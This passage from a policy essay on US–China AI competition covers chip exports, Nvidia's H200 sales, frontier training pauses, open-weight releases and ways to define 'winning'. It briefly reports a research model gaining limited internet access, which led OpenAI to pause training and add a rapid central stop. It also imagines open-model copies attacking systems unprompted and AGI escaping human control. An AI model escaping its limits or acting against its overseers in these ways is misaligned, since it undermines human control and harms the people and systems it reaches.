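Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a more revealing statement, a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that humans didn't expect and threaten human survival. Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs, who adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view. The article didn't call for slowing down, but it makes it harder to believe that nobody in Beijing has thought about superintelligence. A government that fears losing control of such a system could decide to avoid building one, or to build one before anybody else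 does.

### Would more chips change the aim?

Perhaps Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency only because they can't get enough chips to do anything else. Chan partly agrees, telling Congress that they do so "largely out of necessity". In the DigiChina forum, Charles Sun of Yale argues that when computing power is scarce, it makes commercial sense for DeepSeek to give its models away and compete on efficiency, and that this happens to serve the state's goals too. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale wouldn't make sense for labs with fewer chips and less money.

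The shortage of chips also affects what the state does. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China notes that the five-year plan calls for a national network to send work to data centres with spare capacity. The plan also encourages companies to move from their own small data centres to large cloud providers, which use chips more efficiently. She cites a cloud utilisation rate of about 28% in China and 60% in the United States. These measures would help a country short of chips, whatever it wanted to use the chips for.

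But the chip shortage can't explain the whole strategy, because the strategy predates it. In 2015, well before the broad American chip controls of 2022, the government launched Internet+, a programme to spread the internet through different industries, and AI+ follows the same pattern.

Beijing has also turned down chips it could have had, limiting imports of Nvidia's H200 to protect its own chip industry after Washington allowed the sales. A government that thought AGI was two years away and would decide everything should have bought as many as possible. This is the best evidence that Beijing isn't sprinting toward AGI. It is weaker evidence about Beijing's long-run aims, since a government preparing for a 20-year contest might also limit imports to avoid depending on its rival.

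The explanations would be easier to tell apart if China had plenty of chips. The table shows what each would lead us to expect.

| What to watch | AI is mainly an economic tool | Beijing wants AGI first | Scarcity is driving the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of extra chips | Mostly running models for firms and public services | Mostly training the largest possible models and automating AI research | Labs copy American spending patterns as soon as they can |
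| Foreign chips | Import limits continue while local producers grow | The state buys all it can get for its best labs | Companies buy freely if the government lets them |
| Organisation | Many companies compete | The state gathers chips and researchers in one or a few projects | Each large company builds its own giant cluster |
| Official plans | Adoption targets, with AGI in the background | A date, a budget and a person in charge of AGI | Efficiency gets less attention as supply improves |

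So far the import limits, the adoption targets and the large number of competing companies favour the economic explanation. Transformer also found no concerted move by the government to centralise computing power. The planned national network doesn't contradict this, because it would send small jobs to idle data centres, not gather thousands of chips to train one model. But Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, notes that the five-year plan includes exploring "ultra-large" computing clusters, so it matters who gets to use them.

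Extra chips wouldn't immediately show whether the government is pursuing AGI. Running AI agents takes a great deal of computing power, so a company could use most of a huge data centre to serve paying customers and have little left for training. A secret AGI project also wouldn't appear in a public plan.

The American chip controls make it harder to find out what the Chinese government is trying to achieve. As long as they work, China can't show what it would do with enough chips, and Americans can attribute its restraint to the controls. A supporter of the controls could reasonably reply that nobody should want to find out by letting China have the chips.

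### If only one country is racing

If the US and Chinese governments have different aims, both could claim victory in 2030. An American company might have built AGI, while more than 90% of Chinese companies used AI agents. Each government would have what it wanted, unless the AGI escaped human control or gave America the power to threaten China.

Those exceptions matter because a disaster would harm both countries, but they would not share the gains from winning. In the earlier examples, a country competing for world domination could accept a 30% chance of disaster, while one competing for faster growth could accept about 3%. If America believes it is competing for domination and China believes it is competing for growth, America may take a risk ten times larger than any China would take itself. China could respond by asking for international limits, trying to sabotage the American project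 or starting its own.

America might keep racing even if it learned that China wasn't. In the game representing the advocates' view, racing alone was worth 4 and mutual restraint 3, so America would gain by racing against a rival that held back. But it would have less reason to hurry, because three extra months of safety tests wouldn't cause it to lose AGI to a country that wasn't trying to build it first.

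China might also reach AGI without making it a national goal. A Chinese company that trails American labs by 6 to 12 months will reach AGI soon after they do if it keeps improving its products, and the government could then take control of the result. For an American planner, the size of the gap may therefore matter more than Beijing's intentions, because intentions can change in a week and large data centres take much longer to build.

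In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears the argument that America can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. The claim that China won't slow down could mean either that Beijing is determined to reach AGI first or that Chinese companies will keep following American ones. In the second case, an American slowdown would slow the Chinese companies too, to the extent that they learn from American models. Chan thinks copying explains only part of their progress, so America would still lose some of its lead.

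### Can believing in a race create one?

The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a US–China race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He and his co-authors argue that American companies and officials have mostly projected their own hopes and fears about AGI onto China. He thinks the fiction could come true, because a government that believes its rival is racing has a reason to race too.

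The stag hunt from the discussion of AGI shows how this could happen. In that game, holding back made sense only if a country thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that its rival would too. Suppose both governments would hold back if they trusted each other, but each puts the chance that the other will at only one in four. Both then race, and each gets a payoff of 1 instead of 5. Each sees the other racing and concludes that its suspicion was justified.

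Something like this may already have happened with chips. Chan says that two rounds of American restrictions, in Trump's first term and then under Biden, shocked Beijing into making self-sufficiency a priority across the whole supply chain. R. David Edelman of MIT, a former White House official who appeared with Chan on the Brookings podcast, asks whether the restrictions also strengthened the economic nationalists in Beijing, though he admits that "we may never know". In 2014, well before these restrictions, China had already set out to become a leading chipmaker, so America probably accelerated the effort more than it caused it.

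Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there told her that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. This is only one conversation, but it suggests that a slogan written for American voters can weaken Chinese advocates of AI safety, whom Americans would want to succeed.

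Triolo worries most about each side's perceptions. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, his article in The Cairo Review, argues that believing the other side is ahead could be more dangerous than the facts, especially if secretive companies work closely with their governments and the two countries barely talk. He thinks officials in Beijing know about the American theory of decisive advantage but probably haven't thought through what it implies, and if they come to accept it, they will have learned it partly from Washington.

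Edelman disagrees that the race is mainly an American idea. He thinks American officials use the idea largely to justify policies after the fact, while in China it is "more baked into the dynamic", with political and economic pressure behind it. The combative language of the five-year plan supports his view. But a country can race for industrial strength without racing for AGI, so he and Ó hÉigeartaigh could both be right.

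A harder objection is that AI could bring lasting power to whichever country leads, even if China isn't yet competing for it. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself accepts, in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that AI could at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely and turn it into lasting global power. If that is plausible, an American official can reasonably prepare for China to recognize this and start competing. The claim that the race is a fiction is therefore strong as a description of Chinese policy up to 2026 but much weaker as a forecast.

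Reassurance would take more than words, since a government that was secretly racing would also deny it. China could let American inspectors check how it uses its largest computing clusters, and America could do the same in return. The two governments could discuss this in their new dialogue, but Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has already warned that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and he would probably see inspections as global governance.

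## Three policy decisions judged by each definition

Without agreement about what winning means, American officials and AI companies have already had to decide whether to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China, whether to slow the training of frontier models, and whether to release strong open-weight models. The same choice can be a win by one of the six definitions and a loss by another.

### Selling the H200 to China

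In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. In January officials began considering each application separately instead of refusing such sales by default. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the government also charged a 25% tariff on the chips, which passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan.

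Companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips to China between December and May, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The total includes a similar chip from AMD. About 272,000 of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as companies backed by the Chinese military.

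Few of the chips reached mainland China. In July a Commerce official told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent got their first deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November several big Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each. Another 600,000 were in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't approve large-scale imports.

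Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation in the three months to 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, that would be 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number approved. The company stopped shipping them in November, and its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, didn't explain why.

Kress was in charge because Jensen Huang had just left amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The board consulted senior American officials and reinstated Huang after 11 days (Tatlow, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security*). On 3 December, senators of both parties asked him critical questions (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

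Huang had defended the sales for years. In April he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reported that he also argues restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. On this view, sales bring in revenue, keep Chinese programmers on Nvidia's software and leave Huawei with less money to improve its chips. The administration also thought China could have "good enough" computing power without endangering America's lead, according to Colin Kahl's *The Myth of the AI Race* (QOSHE, 2026).

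Chhabra (2025) argued against the sales in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony for Anthropic just before Trump's decision. He said China had plenty of engineers and electricity but too few advanced chips, so selling it H200s would relieve its main shortage. He compared relaxing the controls to letting China into the World Trade Organization, which he considers a historic mistake. He also doubted that Beijing would let itself become dependent on American chips, and expected it to buy them only until it could make its own.

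The events of 2026 supported part of each case. Chhabra was right about the shortage, because Chinese companies wouldn't have wanted millions of chips if they already had enough computing power. He was also right about dependence, since Beijing turned away most of the chips. Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise thinks Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than rely on better Nvidia hardware. Beijing's refusal also weakens the argument about Huawei's income, because Beijing can reserve customers for Huawei whether or not Washington allows Nvidia to sell.

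The revenue argument depends on whether Nvidia has chips to spare. When the company stopped its Chinese sales, Kress said demand for its newer chips would keep overall revenue up. If other customers will buy everything Nvidia can make, a sale to China mostly replaces a sale to someone else.

Denial has a weakness too, because Chinese companies can get American chips in other ways. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If an H200 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, all 879,000 approved chips would draw about 1.3 gigawatts. Smuggling may therefore have supplied more computing power than the licences would have if Beijing had let every chip in.

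The public evidence for that estimate is suggestive but not conclusive. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of the gap exists because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first sent them. Nanos and colleagues infer that many of the rerouted machines are AI servers because their average price is about $400,000. But ordinary servers are legal to sell to China, and the company behind the estimate sells data on the chip trade.

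We can judge the decision itself by assuming that all the approved chips reached Chinese companies. They would have outnumbered the 750,000 newest chips that Huawei expected to make in 2026. By the definitions that count reaching AGI first or leading on benchmarks, the sale would be a loss, because Chinese labs could train bigger models and run more experiments. The sale would matter more under the benchmark definition, which counts any narrowing of the US lead, than under the AGI definition, where it matters only if it helps China reach AGI first.

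It would probably also be a loss by the military definition. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list. Those companies also do a lot of civilian business, so most of the chips might have run shopping sites and chatbots, but the US government would have had little control over how the companies used them.

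The sale's effect on market share is harder to judge. Each H200 in China adds to America's share of the world's computing power, which was David Sacks's test. But Anthropic points out that if Chinese companies can meet their needs at home with American chips, China can export more of its own, so America might gain customers in China but lose them elsewhere. The sale could also improve the Chinese models that compete with American ones abroad, so the result is unclear under Sriram Krishnan's broader test, which covers the whole stack.

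The effect on productivity would be small. Sales of $2.4 billion a quarter equal about 0.03% of American output, and extra chips would help Chinese firms only if a lack of computing power was holding them back. As for standards, the sale would keep more Chinese programmers using Nvidia's software, a modest gain that Beijing was already trying to prevent.

### Slowing frontier training

OpenAI and Anthropic paused training new models because of the hacking incidents they disclosed in July 2026, then largely resumed after improving their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies later signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier". Scott Bessent gave the usual reply on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

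Twelve days later, OpenAI paused again. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller experiments continue. Anthropic has also paused releases of new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable.

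Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of six weeks. A small effect makes sense when one company delays one stage of its work and its competitors carry on. The estimate suggests that the delay is unlikely either to hand victory to China or to give the world much more time. But the delay was meant to make Anthropic's next model safer, and the estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities will arrive, not how much safer the extra work will make that model.

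In September Brookings held a discussion called "Can we slow down AI without losing to China?" The answer depends on the definition of losing and on how many companies slow down and for how long.

The benchmark definition is the strictest, because it measures the lead in time. If every American company had stopped for six weeks while Chinese companies continued at full speed, America would have lost six weeks of its lead. A delay at Anthropic alone shortens the lead by less, and perhaps not at all if OpenAI or Google has the best model.

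If winning means reaching AGI first, a delay loses the competition only if it lets China get there first. A six-week pause at one company is very unlikely to do that, but a year-long halt across America could. Bessent's argument is therefore much stronger against a long pause that China doesn't join than against the pauses companies have actually made.

Holding back a finished model does more immediate harm to market share than delaying the training of the next one. But a customer who leaves Anthropic may go to OpenAI, which leaves the American share unchanged. The government's restrictions were more likely to help Chinese suppliers. The Center for American Progress reports that officials used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a limited release of GPT-5.6. The same secret licensing framework exempted Chinese open-weight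 models, so a company that lost access to Fable could have turned to one of those.

How much a delay hurts the armed forces depends on what they use AI for. A few months' lead can matter a great deal in cyberattack, but a logistics unit that hasn't learned to use the current model won't be hurt by waiting for the next one. The same is true of most businesses. When executives use AI for an hour and a half a week, a six-week delay to a future model barely affects productivity.

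A pause can be a gain under the definition based on rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have called for a coordinated slowdown, and other countries have more reason to listen to companies that have stopped their own training. The companies could be more persuasive still if they published the safety methods they develop during the pause. The Center for American Progress thinks America should share such research even if China doesn't, because Chinese labs might use it to make their models safer.

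### Releasing strong American open-weight models

OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, but by late 2026 the House committees had found no American open-weight model that matched the best Chinese models on price and performance. Axios attributes the growing demand for open-weight models to cost, uncertainty about regulation and companies' wish for more control. An American lab could meet that demand by releasing a model about as good as China's best open one, or go further and publish the weights of a frontier model, which would have very different consequences.

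The more modest release would give Chinese labs and criminals little they didn't already have. It might still increase the total danger, because a model from a trusted American company could spread to more people, and it might be better at some harmful task even if its overall score was the same. The developer could test its ability at harmful tasks before releasing it.

By the share definition, this would be a clear gain if companies like Airbnb switched to the American model. Businesses in both countries would become more productive, and American firms might benefit more if they had been avoiding Chinese models for security reasons. Foreign developers would build more tools around the American model's formats, which could help America set informal standards. American and allied armed forces could run the model on closed networks, though China's armed forces could do the same.

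The release would have little effect on the frontier benchmark lead or the race to AGI, because it wouldn't reveal the best American methods. It could take business from OpenAI and Anthropic, leaving them less money for research, but that loss would be small if the model mainly replaced free Chinese models.

Publishing the weights of an American frontier model would win more users but give away most of the lead that the benchmark definition measures. A Chinese lab could improve the weights and release the result within weeks. It could also use the model to automate its own research, so America would lose ground in the race to AGI too. A free copy would work as well as the original on a Chinese military network.

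Even without a hostile government, an open model would be hard to control. OpenAI's 35-second stop works because the company runs the computers. If thousands of people had copies of an open model and it began attacking systems without being asked to, no company could shut down every copy. Open release lets outside researchers look for faults, but finding one would not repair the copies already downloaded. Open release would also weaken America's influence over safety rules, because America would be asking other countries to control powerful models after giving up control of its own.

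Those who favour releasing more can reply that China will publish equally strong models in 6 to 12 months anyway. That is a serious point, but defenders can use those months to fix their software. China also may not publish such models. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese labs seemed to be keeping their best models private, and the Center for American Progress reports that some experts took Xi's July speech as a hint of restrictions on open models. If China does stop publishing strong models, a modest American release could win more customers, and it would be harder to defend an American frontier release by saying that China would soon publish an equivalent.

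Washington hasn't settled its policy on the open release of AI models. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule on chips also abolished the export-control category for model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025. That removes one possible obstacle to an open release, but it doesn't pay developers to give away models they could sell.

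The table assumes that China received all the approved H200s and that the training delay affected only one company.

| Definition of winning | Selling H200s | Six-week training delay | Open model as good as China's best | Open model at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching AGI first | Loss: more compute for Chinese labs | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | Loss: rivals can use it for research |
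| Leading on benchmarks | Loss: the gap narrows | Small loss at most | Almost no effect | Large loss: rivals can copy it |
| Supplying most of the world's AI | Gain in chips, possible loss in models | Almost no effect | Gain | Gain in users, loss of revenue |
| Holding a military edge | Probable loss | Small loss at most | Roughly neutral | Loss, especially in cyberattack |
| Raising productivity faster | Roughly neutral | Almost no effect | Probable gain | Both countries gain; unclear who gains more |
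| Writing the standards | Small gain through software | Possible gain in trust | Gain in informal standards | Gain in informal standards, loss of trust on safety |

### Which of these goals matter in themselves?

Few people would care who led on a benchmark if the lead made nobody safer, richer or more influential. Compute and market share are also useful mainly for what they bring. Productivity is nearly an end in itself, since higher output per hour is most of what economists mean by prosperity. A military edge is only a means to security, and could reduce security by frightening the other side into attacking.

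The government treats these goals as means when they conflict. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security promises to promote "the global adoption of American technology", but also to keep that technology from being used in ways that threaten national security. If market share were the real goal, the bureau would have no reason to refuse a customer.

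The case for pursuing any of the means therefore depends on several steps, each leading to the next. American officials restrict chips to keep a lead in compute, which is supposed to produce better models, which are supposed to make the country more secure. If each of the three steps has an independent 70% chance of working, the chance that all three work is about 34%.

Compute clearly helps produce better models. It makes larger training runs possible, and Anthropic adds that researchers need it to test ideas for using chips more efficiently. But America's lead is only 6 to 12 months, even though its companies control about seven times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, according to Kahl's article in QOSHE. Copying, rented chips and the use of computers to serve customers instead of training models erase much of the advantage. Brookings notes that Chinese start-ups are short of capital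 as well as chips, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Chip controls may therefore get credit for part of a lead that America's richer investors would have produced anyway.

The argument that better models bring security is weaker. Kahl argues that an edge in one part of AI doesn't automatically bring one in the others, and expects each country to lead in different parts. Even Chhabra, who wants to protect America's frontier lead, says America could build the best models and still lose if it were slow to use them. He cites estimates that China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's, and that its shipbuilding capacity is over 200 times as large. A better model could help America design ships, but America would still need the shipyards to build them.

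Better models don't automatically produce prosperity either, since most of the executives surveyed had seen no effect on productivity.

Market share brings influence only if customers can't easily replace the supplier. China has this influence in rare earths and magnets, where Chhabra describes Beijing handing out export licences to America and its allies. Opening a new mine and refinery takes years, but a company can often replace a downloaded model in an afternoon. The H200 falls between the two. Chinese companies wanted millions, but Beijing preferred to do without most of them, so the offer gave Washington little influence.

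### When the measure improves and the goal doesn't

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. For example, a school judged on exam results may teach only what is in the exam. In AI, pursuing a measure can even damage the goal it stands for.

Technopolis News reports that Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary had revenue of $104 billion in 2025. Measured by market share, that would look like buyers in South-East Asia choosing American technology over Huawei's. But critics say that as much as 20% of Nvidia's revenue comes from demand linked to China, and investigators suspect that some of the chips sold to Megaspeed went there illegally. If they are right, the sales that made America look most successful by this measure also strengthened China, the rival they were supposed to hold back.

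A benchmark lead can cause similar trouble. If public rankings push companies to release models before testing them properly, the country may extend its lead but become less secure.

Denying chips to China is also only a means, though its supporters sometimes treat each blocked shipment as a success. In The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo argues that the American effort to slow China risks a conflict and undermines work on a global framework for AI safety. Brookings says the competition strengthens China's incentives to build a fully independent chip supply chain. A full account has to weigh these drawbacks against whatever security the controls provide, but they don't show that the controls are a mistake, because selling the chips is also dangerous. The Center for American Progress suggests limiting the damage by keeping disputes over chip controls and copied models from taking up all the time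 in talks about losing control of AI.

Officials could guard against Goodhart's law by measuring the goal directly. If they want a lead so that hospitals can repair their software before attackers get an equally good model, they can count how many hospitals have repaired it. If they want foreign customers for influence, they can check whether any government changed a decision because it relied on American technology. These outcomes are harder to count than chips, but improving them would be worthwhile whichever country was ahead.

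### Would a scorecard settle it?

A government that cares about several definitions could weight each one, score every policy against them and choose the policy with the highest weighted total. Suppose it scores a gain as 1, a loss as −1 and anything neutral as 0. Selling all the approved H200s would score −1 each for AGI, benchmarks and military power, 1 each for share (counting only chips) and standards, and 0 for productivity. With equal weights, the total is about −0.17, so the government should refuse. If share gets half the weight and the other five get a tenth each, the total is 0.3, so it should sell.

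Writing the weights down makes officials say what they are willing to give up. Someone who supports the sale would have to admit that they value share far more than a lead at the frontier. It can also show when an argument doesn't matter. A six-week delay at one company has several tiny effects, and they don't add up to a national defeat under any sensible set of weights.

But the total depends on how the government divides up the list. All three losses from the H200 sale would come from Chinese companies getting more computing power. If the government counts them as one item and gives the resulting four items equal weights, the total changes from −0.17 to 0.25. This reverses the recommendation, although nobody has changed their mind about the facts or what matters.

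Policy can also have aims that none of the six definitions counts as winning, such as calm relations with Beijing. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. That aim affected at least how the president explained the policy, and calm relations may matter more to security than a month's lead.

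The most serious problem is that a weight can represent either how much officials care about a goal or how likely they think one picture of the competition is to be correct. In the earlier example, a country could accept up to a 30% chance of disaster if the winner would dominate the world, but only 4.5% if the two sides would split a market 60 to 40. Giving those two prizes equal weight produces a limit of about 17%.

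That calculation would be reasonable for a government that thought the two outcomes equally likely and accepted the example's values. It would be a poor compromise between officials who were each sure of a different outcome, because all of them would think the limit badly wrong. They would do better to look for evidence about whether the winner could dominate than to bargain over the weights. Until they have that evidence, they could set a maximum acceptable risk of disaster before adding up any scores, so that no gain in market share could justify exceeding it.
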